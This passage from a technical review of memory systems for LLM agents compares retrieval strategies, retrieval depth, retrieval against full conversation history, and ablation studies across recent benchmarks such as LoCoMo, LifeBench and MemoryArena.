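- **Utilisation failures**, in which at least one relevant record was in the prompt but the answer was still wrong, affected 4% to 8%.
- **Hallucinations**, in which the answer contradicted the retrieved records, affected 0.4% to 1.4%.

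The model seldom failed once it had the right evidence, which supports the emphasis on retrieval. But the error categories don't fully separate writing, retrieval and reasoning. "Retrieval failure" also covers details that the write step had already discarded, which no search could have found. If a question needs two records and the search finds only one, the error counts as a utilisation failure.

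Results from other tasks suggest that the write strategy can matter much more. When Bao and colleagues replaced raw passages with extracted facts while keeping the same embedding model and reranker, their MemoryAgentBench score fell by 19.6 points, five times the loss from removing the reranker. The largest drop, from 47.7 to 15.4, was on tasks that require the model to learn from examples. Fact extraction probably damaged the examples. LoCoMo questions are mostly about things people said, which short facts preserve better than they preserve examples.

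### Search directed by the model

When the evidence is spread over several sessions, a single search often misses part of it. Suppose the user asks whether she could make Ana's salad again for a new colleague who has the same allergy as Ana. A search for "colleague" and "allergy" may not find the recipe. A model that chooses its own searches can first look up Ana's allergy, then search for the salad and check its ingredients.

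*MemRetriever* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) trains a model to choose records. At each step, the model reviews the evidence gathered so far, then runs several searches in parallel when it is unclear where to look, runs one precise search for a missing fact, or removes irrelevant and duplicate records. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient or reaches the step limit.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, found a need for follow-up searches in task history. In a sample of 60 questions about agents' past actions, they found that one system, PlugMem, had stored the answers to 98%. Yet PlugMem answered only 17% to 25% of questions correctly on the three benchmarks from which the sample came. It returned a short note for each question, and the answering model could not request the detailed log behind it.

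The paper's own system, AutoMEM, lets the model search text, open a record, read a short history in full or query an index. A judge then decides whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, identifies what is missing. The table compares AutoMEM with simpler methods on LoCoMo.

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMEM, repeated search | 67.3% | 24,800 |
| AutoMEM, one pass | 63.5% | 6,900 |
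| Full conversation in the prompt | 61.5% | 19,800 |
| Text search and reading only | 45.0% | 10,800 |

Repeating the search gained 3.8 points but used more than three times as many tokens as a single pass. The model that could only search and read text did worst, so control over the search was not enough by itself.

*LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for memory search, likewise found that a model searching with text patterns ranked records better than embeddings with a reranker, by 5 points on simple LoCoMo questions and 8 on multi-hop ones. The text-pattern search used a much larger model and averaged about 80,000 tokens per simple question and 209,000 per multi-hop question. *SmartSearch* (2026) argues that much of this computation is unnecessary, because models mostly pick out names from the question, search for them and read the results. An ordinary program can do the same, including follow-up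 searches for names it finds along the way.

Neither approach solves the macaron problem. Before the first search, the model has only the request, so it would have to think of allergies without any hint that the store mentions them. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible hidden connection, but a program can check every record in the store.

### Learned value in MemRL

A record's usefulness is easier to estimate when the agent can see how its tasks turn out. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a memory system that learns from these outcomes without changing the base model. Each record contains a description of a past task, an account of what the agent did, and a value Q that estimates how well tasks go when the record is in the prompt.

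Retrieval has two stages. The program first discards records whose task description is not similar enough to the new task, and keeps the closest of the rest as candidates. It then ranks the candidates by

score = (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q

where λ sets how much the learned value counts. Similarity and Q enter this formula as z-scores, meaning the number of standard deviations by which they lie above or below the candidates' average. After the task, the program updates each record it used:

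Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α sets how quickly the value changes.

Suppose three past repairs pass the similarity filter for a new date error. Each began with a Q value of 0.5, and α is 0.3. Pinning the library failed the last time the agent tried it, so its value fell to 0.35. Correcting the date format succeeded, so its value rose to 0.65. The agent has not reused the third repair, which changed a time zone, so its value is still 0.5.

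| Past repair | Similarity | Q | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the library | 0.90 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Correct the format | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Change the time zone | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

Similarity alone would put the pinned library first, while MemRL chooses the format correction.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on coding, household tasks in a text-based simulation, operating-system and database tasks, and difficult exam questions. After ten rounds on the same tasks, its average success rate was 77.2%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary similarity search and 63.1% without memory. On new tasks, which did not include exam questions, the rates were 79.4%, 76.5% and 70.9%, so similarity search provided about two thirds of MemRL's improvement over no memory. MemRL worked best when it weighted similarity and value equally and retrieved a moderate number of records.

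Success rates rose from 21.5% in the group of records with the lowest values to 88.1% in the group with the highest. This is partly a result of the method, since a record's value, Q, is a running average of such outcomes. However, about 12% of the highest-valued records described failed attempts. A near miss can evidently contain a useful lesson, so deleting every record of a failure would be a mistake.

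MemRL needs reliable feedback and tasks that resemble one another. When the prompt contains several records, the feedback doesn't show which of them helped, so an unhelpful record can gain value by appearing beside a good one. The similarity filter also removes essential records that don't resemble the task. In the broader comparison by Chen and colleagues, which consisted largely of questions about stored text, MemRL had the worst average rank of all the methods. Choosing records by learned value seems best suited to agents that repeat similar work and can check the results.

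### Overlapping groups of steps

A long task may contain hundreds of steps, and a later request may need several that are far apart. In *When Does Overlap Help?*, Chen and Sun (2026) tested whether it helps to group related steps before searching. Their system, OSU-Mem, groups steps that mention the same entity (such as a file or an account number), use the same tool, belong to the same subgoal or have similar embeddings. A step can belong to up to five groups. OSU-Mem compares the request with the average embedding of each group, then adds the steps from the best matches to the prompt until it reaches a token limit.

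The comparison between grouped search and flat search, which ranks steps individually, used 328 queries built from the logs of tool-using agents. The table shows how grouping changed the percentage of queries for which the search found at least two of the necessary steps.

| What the necessary steps shared | Queries | Limit of 256 tokens | Limit of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool and an entity | 56 | +17.9 points | +16.1 points |
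| An entity only | 44 | +15.9 points | +22.7 points |
| A tool only | 96 | −3.1 points | −14.6 points |
| Neither | 132 | −12.9 points | −36.4 points |

At the 256-token limit, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, with an overall difference of −1.0 point. Only the results for steps that shared both a file and a tool, or neither, were statistically significant at that limit. When steps share both, the program can reach them through either group. Steps that share neither are each grouped with unrelated steps, which pull the group's average embedding away from the request. A flat search avoids this by comparing the request with each step directly.

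The test was somewhat artificial because Chen and Sun joined short logs into longer ones and made each query's embedding from a noisy average of the steps it was supposed to find. In another test, which used queries in ordinary language and steps chosen to share tools and entities, overlapping groups beat non-overlapping ones but only matched the flat search. In the agent logs, only 17% of queries needed steps that shared both a tool and an entity, while 40% needed steps that shared neither. A developer can check these proportions in a sample of real logs before building such an index.

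## How much retrieved memory helps before it hurts

After ranking the stored records, a program gives the base model only the top k, where k is called the retrieval depth. If k is small, the record the user needs may be left out. A larger k makes this less likely, but the base model then has to find that record among many others, and the developer pays for all of their tokens.

### The argument for retrieving more

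The argument for a large k has three premises:

- A larger k raises recall, so more of the needed evidence reaches the prompt.
- Higher recall raises accuracy.
- Extra records do no harm, because the model can ignore them.

If all of them hold, a developer should set k as high as the context window and the budget allow.

Recall rises with k, the number of records retrieved. As long as the ranking stays the same, the top 20 records include the top ten, so a larger k can't lower recall. But the gains shrink because a decent search puts most of the useful records near the top. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *All-in-One Memory* for AiO-Mem, an agent that searches a store of past events several times before it answers.

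| Events returned per search | Recall | Average tokens retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.6% | 2,197 |
| 20 | 88.2% | 7,743 |
| 30 | 90.8% | 11,137 |

Going from five events to 30 raised recall by 17 points but used five times as much text. Recall rose by 2.6 points per thousand added tokens between five and 20 events, but by only 0.8 between 20 and 30.

Accuracy usually rises with recall, but not proportionally. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested TIDER, a search system that estimates when the events in question happened and favours records from those dates. The benchmark, LifeBench, contains a synthetic year of chats, phone logs and notes for each of ten people. Raising k from 10 to 20 increased TIDER's recall from 33.2% to 48.4% and GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 52.7% to 61.5%.

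Recall here is the average share of the needed evidence that the search found. Accuracy was higher than recall because a model can sometimes answer from part of the evidence, and because some questions are multiple choice, so guessing helps. Even when Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini exactly the evidence it needed, it got only 83.3% of the answers right.

At k = 10, a plain semantic search found nearly as much of the evidence as TIDER (32.7% compared with 33.2%), but its accuracy was 5.8 points lower. A language model judged which evidence the search had found, so the recall figures are approximate. Even so, the gap in accuracy suggests that the other text in the prompt also matters.

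The weakest premise is that extra records do no harm. In *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe U-Mem, which writes short lessons from past tasks and keeps an estimate of how useful each one is. They tested it with the small model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts.

| Lessons retrieved (k) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
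| None | 37.8% |
| 1 | 50.2% |
| 3 | 52.4% |
| 5 | 50.8% |
| 10 | 48.8% |

The results with lessons are averages of five runs, which typically differed by about one point, so the fall from k = 3 to k = 10 is probably real. Wu and colleagues attribute it to less relevant lessons diluting the useful ones, though they did not test this explanation separately. Even with k = 10, the model scored 11 points higher than without memory.

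### A simple model of recall and distraction

A short formula shows how recall and distraction can combine to produce a peak. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a law that anyone has fitted to data:

accuracy(k) = r(k) × p × (1 − d)^(k − 1)

Here r(k) is the recall at depth k, meaning the probability that the one needed record is in the prompt, p is the accuracy when that record is the only one in the prompt, and d is the share of accuracy lost for each extra record. The exponent is k − 1 because one of the k records is the needed one. With r(10) = 0.96, p = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the accuracy at k = 10 is 0.96 × 0.9 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.79.

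| k | Recall r(k) | Accuracy, d = 0.001 | Accuracy, d = 0.01 | Accuracy, d = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If each extra record lowers accuracy by 0.1%, the curve is still rising at k = 20. At 1% it peaks at k = 10, and at 3% it peaks at k = 5. The best number of records to retrieve with the same search can therefore differ considerably, depending on how easily extra records distract the base model.

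Raising the depth from k₁ to k₂ pays off only if recall grows by a larger factor than distraction takes away:

r(k₂) / r(k₁) > 1 / (1 − d)^(k₂ − k₁)

Raising the number of retrieved records, k, from 10 to 20 increases recall by about 2%, so the ten extra records help only if each lowers accuracy by no more than 0.2%. From k = 5 to k = 10, the limit is about 1.3% per record. AiO-Mem's recall figures give a similar limit. If all of its events went straight to the answering model, going from 20 to 30 would help only if each extra event lowered accuracy by less than 0.3%.

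The value of p cancels out of this comparison. There is therefore no reason to use a larger k with a base model that is better at answering questions in general, unless it is also better at ignoring distractors.

The formula treats all extra records as equally harmful, although a record that closely resembles the request is more likely to mislead the model than an unrelated one. It also assumes that each request needs exactly one record, so it counts a second useful record as a distractor. That assumption is a poor fit for lessons like those in U-Mem, since several may help a little and none may be essential.

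The formula gives an accuracy of zero when the needed record is missing, but a model can still guess or use what it learned in training, as Qwen2.5-7B must have done for the 37.8% of HotpotQA questions it answered correctly without memory. The formula also doesn't account for the length and order of the records or contradictions between them.

### Five sweeps of retrieval depth

Researchers look for the best depth by running a sweep, which tests the same system with several values of k. Two other tests are useful for comparison with those of AiO-Mem, TIDER and U-Mem.

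*MEMROLE* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play characters from novels, using records that summarise earlier scenes from the character's point of view. For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, dialogue quality rose by 3.2 points as k, the maximum number of records retrieved, increased from 0 to 5. It rose by another 0.6 up to k = 10, then fell by 0.8 at k = 20. A separate score for consistent reasoning fell by 1.1 points between k = 10 and k = 20, to below its level at k = 5. Characters with fewer than k memories got all they had, so the effect of retrieving 20 actual records may be larger.

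*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriMem, which searches short facts extracted from messages, then adds the original messages and a profile of the person concerned. It performed best with 25 facts and worse with fewer or more.

| System | Task | Base model | One record | Best k | Nearby results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Mem | Questions that need several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | Lesson from a past task | 3 | 3.6 points lower at k = 10 |
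| MemRole | Playing characters from novels | MemRole-8B | Summary of an earlier scene | 10 | 0.6 lower at k = 5, 0.8 lower at k = 20 |
| AiO-Mem | Questions about long conversations | Qwen3-4B | Event from a conversation | 10 | 1.8 lower at k = 5, 0.7 lower at k = 15 |
| TriMem | Questions about long conversations | – | Extracted fact with its source | 25 | Lower on both sides |
| TIDER | Questions about a year of daily life | GPT-5-mini | Group of related items | 100 | 0.5 lower at k = 20 |

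The "best" values in this table look more precise than they are. AiO-Mem's score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Wang and colleagues tried four limits on search steps, and F1 was highest at k = 10 for each, but the lead over the next best k was 0.2 to 1.4 points. They also trained a separate model for each setting, so some of the difference may come from training. The system's headline result is the highest score from the 12 settings, and picking the highest tends to favour a lucky one.

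TIDER's curve does not have a clear peak. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for TIDER and for semantic search alone.

| k | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDER | 52.7 | 61.5 | 60.8 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Semantic search | 46.9 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 57.7 |

There were 408 questions, so k = 100 leads k = 20 by two questions, and the dip at k = 40 is 13 questions. If recall grows smoothly, the formula gives a single peak. The second rise could be noise, or the search may have ranked some of the evidence very low. Sheng and colleagues chose k = 20, which makes sense because it gives nearly the same accuracy as k = 100 with a fifth of the records.

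### Why the best k differs between systems

One reason is that a "record" can be almost any size. Five of AiO-Mem's events take up about 2,200 tokens, while TriMem's 25 facts, together with the original messages and profiles, take up about 1,200. TriMem therefore retrieves five times as many records but about half as much text. A record in TIDER is a group of related items, nearly nine on average, so retrieving k = 20 records returns about 170 items.

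The systems also define k differently. In AiO-Mem, k is the number of events each search returns. The agent then writes notes on the useful ones, and the answering model reads only the notes. U-Mem has two stores for this kind of task, one for general procedures and one for corrections, and takes k lessons from each, so its best setting, k = 3, puts up to six lessons in the prompt.

A weaker search has to retrieve more memories (a larger k) to find the same evidence. In the LifeBench test, semantic search gained almost 11 points between k = 10 and k = 40, and little after that. By k = 20, TIDER had already scored higher than semantic search did at any k. In U-Mem, selecting three lessons by similarity alone gave 47.8%, about the same as selecting ten with the learned estimates of usefulness. A developer who improves the ranking should therefore test k again, since the old value may now be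 too high.

Tasks differ in how many records they need. Of the 408 LifeBench questions, 130 needed evidence from at least two separate periods, and retrieving only a few records is more likely to miss some of that evidence. In MemRole's data, a character's turn draws on 0.7 memories on average. The model still did best with up to ten memories in the prompt, even though a fair number of them must have been irrelevant.

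Base models probably also differ in how easily extra records distract them. These sweeps can't measure the size of this difference, because the task, the records and the search all change along with the model. The best guide for a new system is a sweep on its own requests, including k = 0 (no retrieval). If several depths give about the same accuracy, the smallest is usually the best choice because it adds the least text to the prompt.

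### When missing evidence matters more than distraction

In *What Should an Agent Remember?*, Huang (2026) reports a test in which distraction did almost no harm. A program reads ten short facts of the form "The slot is value", each with a different slot. It must choose five to keep before it sees the question. Afterwards it passes three of those five to a language model, FLAN-T5-large, which answers the question. Huang ran 300 questions under each condition. In the second row of the table, the program kept the five newest facts and selected the three that shared the most words with the question.

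| Facts in the prompt | Needed fact present | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Three of the five newest | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| All ten | 100% | 73.7% |
| The needed fact alone | 100% | 74.7% |

Adding nine irrelevant facts to the needed one lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, or three questions out of 300. In the formula, each extra fact lowered accuracy by about 0.15% of its value. The same calculation for U-Mem gives about 0.5% per lesson between k = 3 and k = 10, assuming none of the added lessons helped. In the invented example, going from ten records to 20 is worthwhile only if the loss per extra record is below 0.2%, so the two studies would lead to opposite decisions.

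Missing facts caused far more errors. With the five-fact store, the needed fact was absent for 158 of the 300 questions, and the model answered about five of those correctly. It answered another 38 questions wrongly even though it had the fact. Missing facts therefore account for about four in five of the wrong answers (Huang puts it at five in six).

The irrelevant facts in this test were unusually easy to ignore, because each was one short sentence and none was on the same topic as the question. A real history contains many near-duplicates, such as dozens of family dinners. In the LifeBench test, a language model sorted TIDER's 157 wrong answers by cause and attributed 107 of them to records of related events from the wrong time. It attributed only 18 to GPT-5-mini failing despite having enough evidence in the prompt. Similar records do harm partly by crowding the right record out of the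 prompt, and a test with ten unrelated facts can't measure this. FLAN-T5-large is also a small, old model, so the 1.0-point loss is weak evidence of how current models handle long prompts.

Huang's result does not support a larger k either. In a larger run with 600 questions, the search failed to return the needed fact 319 times, and each time the program had already deleted it. The program always found the needed fact when no more than two newer facts had arrived, found it 58.5% of the time with three to five, and never found it with six or more. Replacing the word-matching search with an embedding model did not change these results.

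Huang repeated the test with sentences and questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. This time embedding search did better than word matching, but neither could recover a sentence that was no longer in the store. Keeping more records in the store fixes this kind of failure, and records there use few resources and can't distract the model.

### The length of each record

A long record can contain its own distractors. Suppose the assistant stores the whole 25 May dinner conversation as one record, and the user later asks what Ana is allergic to. Even with k = 1, the prompt includes details about the salad, the mackerel and the user's own diet along with Ana's walnut allergy. A single fact extracted from the conversation would answer the question in one short sentence, but it may lack context that other questions need.

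Sheng and colleagues varied the maximum size of TIDER's groups while always retrieving 20 groups. TIDER answered 57.8% of questions correctly with a limit of 20 items per group, 61.5% with a limit of 40, and 60.5% with a limit of 80. The difference between the last two is only four questions. Small groups may have separated related events, so that 20 groups covered less of what happened. Retrieving plain 512-token passages instead gave 58.6%, so grouping related items helped a little at the two larger limits.

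Some systems avoid choosing a single length for memories by searching text of one length and giving the model text of another. AiO-Mem searches complete events and then condenses what it finds into short notes, which help the model by leaving out text it doesn't need. When Wang and colleagues removed the note-writing step, F1 fell from 61.0 to 50.9, the largest drop in their ablations.

TriMem goes in the other direction, using short extracted facts to find the right place in the history and then adding the original messages. It adds the messages because Sun and colleagues found that the extracted facts lacked wording the answers needed, such as the word "trans" in one conversation. Removing either the messages or the profiles made TriMem's answers noticeably worse. With GPT-4.1-mini, TriMem scored an F1 of 54.3 on LoCoMo using about 1,200 retrieved tokens per question, while SimpleMem, which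 relies on extracted facts, scored 50.3 with about 590. Some of that four-point gain may come from TriMem's prompts, which Sun and colleagues improved automatically on two of the ten LoCoMo conversations.

A developer who compares record lengths should keep the total number of tokens constant. Otherwise, longer records may perform better simply because they give the model more text.

### Retrieval compared with the full history

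The largest possible k is the size of the store, which puts the whole history in the prompt. Recall of anything in the history is then perfect, so any remaining errors come from the base model. Sun and colleagues compared this with retrieval on LoCoMo, using five base models. The table shows F1 scores, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

| Base model | Full conversation (16,863) | Basic retrieval (1,119) | TriMem (about 1,200 to 1,400) |
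|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.9 | 25.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.3 | 25.9 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 16.6 | 21.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5 | 22.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 23.2 | 38.7 |

Giving the model the full conversation used 12 to 14 times as many tokens as TriMem and scored much lower. The conversation's 17,000 tokens would fill less than 2% of the largest context windows now available, so lack of space was not the problem. Basic retrieval also shortens the prompt, but it scored only slightly higher than the full conversation with Qwen3-8B and slightly lower with Llama-3.1-8B. Most of TriMem's advantage must therefore come from something other than a shorter prompt.

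F1 is also an unreliable measure here, because it is based on word overlap and gives a low score to a correct answer in a long sentence. In *H2HMem*, a benchmark of conversations between people who also share pictures, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with both F1 and a judge model. The memory system A-Mem got the highest score from the judge, 57.6 out of 100, compared with 45.7 for basic retrieval. F1 reversed the order, with 23.6 for A-Mem and 30.0 for basic retrieval.

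But retrieval also scored higher than the full history when judge models graded the answers. On LongMemEval, another test of long chat histories, GPT-4.1-mini answered 39.6% of questions correctly with the full history, 59.8% with Mem0 and 82.8% with TriMem. On *H2HMem*, GPT-4.1-nano scored 34.6 with the full text, about 11 points lower than with basic retrieval at k = 5.

The gap between basic retrieval and the full text on *H2HMem* depended strongly on the type of question. When the answer was a single detail in either the text or a picture, basic retrieval scored 51.8 and the full text 26.9. On questions about facts that had changed during the conversation, the two were almost equal, at 45.6 and 45.2. Five retrieved records may be enough to find one detail but may not include the latest version of a fact, while the full text contains every version.

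The full history has done better in other comparisons. In the AutoMEM tests described earlier, it scored only two points below one-pass retrieval. On the REALTALK conversations it scored far above Mem0, so poor retrieval can be worse than none. The full-history results on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and *H2HMem* also come from small or older models, well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Stronger models may handle 17,000 tokens of conversation with much less loss, which would leave cost and speed as the main reasons to retrieve.

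Speed depends on the memory system and on how many questions the user asks. Zhu and colleagues measured how long each method took to store a session, search and answer.

| Method | Storing one session | Searching and answering |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | under 0.01 s | 18.1 s |
| Basic retrieval | 0.7 s | 11.4 s |
| A-Mem | 351 s | 4.6 s |

An average conversation in the benchmark has about 12 sessions. Basic retrieval makes up for its storage time by the second question. A-Mem takes more than an hour to process the same conversation and saves 13.6 seconds per question, so it breaks even only after about 320 questions. The benchmark has about 90 questions per conversation. An assistant can do this work in the background between sessions, when nobody is waiting for an answer, but the developer still has to pay for it. Pasting in the full text would be quicker overall than building such a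 store if the agent has only a few questions to answer about a conversation and will never need it again.

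## How much memory contributes compared with reasoning and tools

A developer who wants a better agent can add a memory module or spend the same money on a stronger base model, more reasoning per request or better tools. Du argues that adding memory often makes a larger difference than changing the base model. Testing this claim requires experiments that change one part of an agent at a time, and their results are easy to misread.

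### What an ablation measures

An ablation removes one component from a working system and measures how far performance falls. The fall shows what the component adds when all the others are present, but not what it would achieve alone. In an invented example, four versions of an agent attempt the same 100 tasks, with or without memory and with or without a reasoning step before acting.

| | No reasoning step | Reasoning step |
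|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20 | 35 |
| Memory | 30 | 60 |

The complete agent solves 60 tasks. Without memory it solves 35, which is 25 fewer, and without reasoning it solves 30, which is 30 fewer. These losses add up to 55, but the complete agent solves only 40 more tasks than the agent with neither, so the two losses can't be shares of the total gain.

Memory alone adds 10 tasks and reasoning alone adds 15. If their effects simply added up, the complete agent would solve 45. It solves 15 more than that, and this surplus is called the interaction:

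interaction = both − memory alone − reasoning alone + neither = 60 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 15

Each ablation counts the whole interaction as a loss, so adding the losses together counts it twice. One way to divide the credit is to average what each component adds when it is added first and when it is added second. This gives memory 17.5 tasks and reasoning 22.5, which add up to 40. The split is only a convention, though, and a developer whose agent already reasons still gains 25 tasks by adding memory.

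An interaction can also be negative. If the complete agent solved only 40 tasks, removing memory would lower the score by five and removing reasoning would lower it by ten, so both would look fairly unimportant. But removing both would halve it to 20, because each component partly makes up for the loss of the other.

Even a correct calculation can mislead if the versions of the agent being compared differ in more than the component being tested. Memory adds text to the prompt and often requires extra model calls, so a fair baseline without memory should be able to use the same amount of computation for something else, such as more attempts. Researchers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than the baseline.

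Some tasks are impossible without memory. If a user states her budget in one session and the agent has to respect it in another, an agent that can't see the first session can only guess. A large performance gap between agents with and without memory on such a task confirms that the agent needed the information. It doesn't show how often real requests need information from earlier sessions, or whether a memory module supplies it better than a pasted transcript would.

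### Forty shopping tasks with and without memory

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 701 tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The tasks cover shopping, group travel, web search, and proofs in mathematics and physics, and average about seven steps each. In a shopping task, the agent might choose a 75-inch television in one session and a stand that fits it in another. In a travel task, someone who joins the group late might ask for a hotel rated at least two levels higher than another member's.

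*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory systems with a memory-free baseline on 40 of the shopping tasks, each with six steps. The systems were Mem0; Hindsight, which stores and recalls information and can reflect on it; and Acontext, which turns past sessions into descriptions of reusable skills. Three base models attempted every task three times under each of the four conditions, for 1,440 runs in total.

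At each step, the program used the current question to retrieve up to three records, then stored the question and the model's answer. The model received none of the earlier conversation, so it could carry choices forward only through the memory system. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a step counted as completed if its answer scored at least 0.6. The table shows progress, the average share of the six steps completed.

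| Base model | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | 0.378 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.233 |
| Average | 0.238 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.261 |

On average, Mem0 and Hindsight each helped the agent complete about half a step more out of six. The agent completed all six steps in only five of the 360 runs with Mem0 (1.4%), three runs with Hindsight, and none with Acontext or the baseline.

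The full-completion rate was a poor measure of how much memory helped here because the individual steps were so hard. If each step succeeded independently 31.6% of the time, only 0.1% of runs would complete all six. For half of the runs to finish, each step would have to succeed about 89% of the time. Memory could have helped a lot at every step without noticeably changing the completion rate.

The benefit depended strongly on the base model. Mem0 raised progress by 0.165 for GPT-5.5 and 0.072 for Claude Opus 4.8, but had no effect for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 had the most room to improve because it scored lowest without memory, but this can't fully explain the pattern, since Gemini also started well below Claude but gained less. The evidence that gains differ between models comes mainly from GPT-5.5, and the differences were no longer statistically significant when Waseem and colleagues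 left it out.

Hindsight's result with GPT-5.5 calls for particular caution because the program fell back on its own simple word-matching search at least once in each of the 120 runs. The score therefore partly reflects that search.

The results for individual steps are roughly what we would expect if memory caused the gains. Mem0 made no reliable difference at the first step, when its store was empty. It raised the judge's score by about 0.10 at the second, fourth and sixth steps, though the evidence for the sixth is weaker. The gains at the third and fifth steps were smaller and not statistically significant, although Mem0 retrieved more records as the task went on.

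Retrieving more records didn't mean using more of them:

| System | Records retrieved per run | Share of records used |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 11.4 | 84% |
| Hindsight | 14.5 | 71% |
| Acontext | 14.7 | 15% |

A record counted as used if the model listed it as used. When the model gave no list, the program estimated use from the overlap between the record and the answer, with a language model as a fallback. The overlap estimate could understate Acontext's figure, because a general description of a skill shares few words with the name of a product. Mem0's 84% leaves out 27 runs in which retrieval failed. The test also put Acontext at a disadvantage because the program erased all memory after each task, so Acontext could not build up skills across tasks.

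The paper's abstract says Acontext's gain of 0.023 is not significant in the task-level analysis, but its results table gives a significant p-value of 0.0125 for the same analysis. The table is probably right, because the reported effect size of 0.41 over 40 tasks implies a p-value of about 0.013. Even so, the gain is only about a seventh of a step, and it was not significant for any of the three models separately.

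The main limitation is that no version of the agent received the full history, although the shopping tasks in *MemoryArena* average about 41,500 tokens and would fit easily into the largest current context windows. The comparison therefore shows the value of having some access to earlier steps, but not whether a memory system was the best way to provide it. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) did include a long-context agent and used the same base model for all methods. According to Waseem and colleagues' summary, the ranking of the methods varied with the type of task.

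### Memory compared with the choice of model

In the shopping tests, switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 without memory raised progress by 0.128. That is less than GPT-5.5 gained from Mem0, but more than either of the other two models gained from it. So Du's claim holds for one of the three models. Du supports the claim with figures from three earlier papers, but none is strong evidence.

According to Du, removing reflection, the process that draws general conclusions from stored events, reduced the characters in the simulated town of *Generative Agents* to repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours. The original paper's ablation measured how believable the characters were, on a rating scale.

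| Version | Believability |
|---|---|
| Complete | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No reflection, planning or memory | 21.21 |

Characters without reflection came second and scored higher than the human crowdworkers, so a collapse seems unlikely. Memory was the last component removed, and removing it lowered the score by a further 4.43 points, about half of the total drop of 8.68. That figure measures only what memory adds on its own, like the ten tasks in the invented example. The test also didn't vary the base model, so it can't show whether memory matters more than the base model.

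Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves each working program in a skill library, a form of task history that it can run again. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compares the complete system with another agent, AutoGPT, and reports a speed ratio of 15.3. Du mistakenly attributes this ratio to the library, writing that Voyager reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without it. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each material.

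| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without the library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one of three runs |

Removing the library from Voyager added one round for wooden tools and made it slightly faster for stone tools. Most of Voyager's advantage over AutoGPT must have come from its other parts, such as those that automatically choose the next goal and check that a task is complete. The library was more useful for harder tools.

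Another test in the paper is close to a two-by-two design, with two agents each tested with and without Voyager's library. The agents had to make four new items in a new world, with three attempts at each. AutoGPT succeeded in none of its 12 attempts without the library and in four of 12 with it. Voyager succeeded in 11 without the library and in all 12 with it. Because Voyager had almost no room to improve its success rate, the number of rounds is more informative. It averaged 26 to 36 rounds per item without the library and 18 to 21 with it.

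Lastly, Du reports that completion on *MemoryArena* fell from over 80% to about 45% when a long-context agent replaced one with active memory. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark paper, in which He and colleagues describe low completion rates for both long-context agents and agents with external memory. In the later *Harness the Memory* (2026), an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on the travel tasks with every type of memory, even though the measure gave credit for partly satisfied requests. None of these results is close to 80%, although scores from different models and set-ups aren't directly comparable.

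A fairer test varies both memory and the base model. *Experience-Evolving Multi-Turn Tool-Use Agent with Hybrid Episodic-Procedural Memory* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with H-EPM, a memory system for agents that use tools while talking to a user. H-EPM records which tool followed which in successful past tasks, sometimes with a short summary of the situation, and uses these records to suggest the next tool. The table shows percentage scores on three benchmarks for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to high.

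| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with H-EPM | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 with H-EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 35.8 | 51.2 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| τ-Bench | 65.8 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
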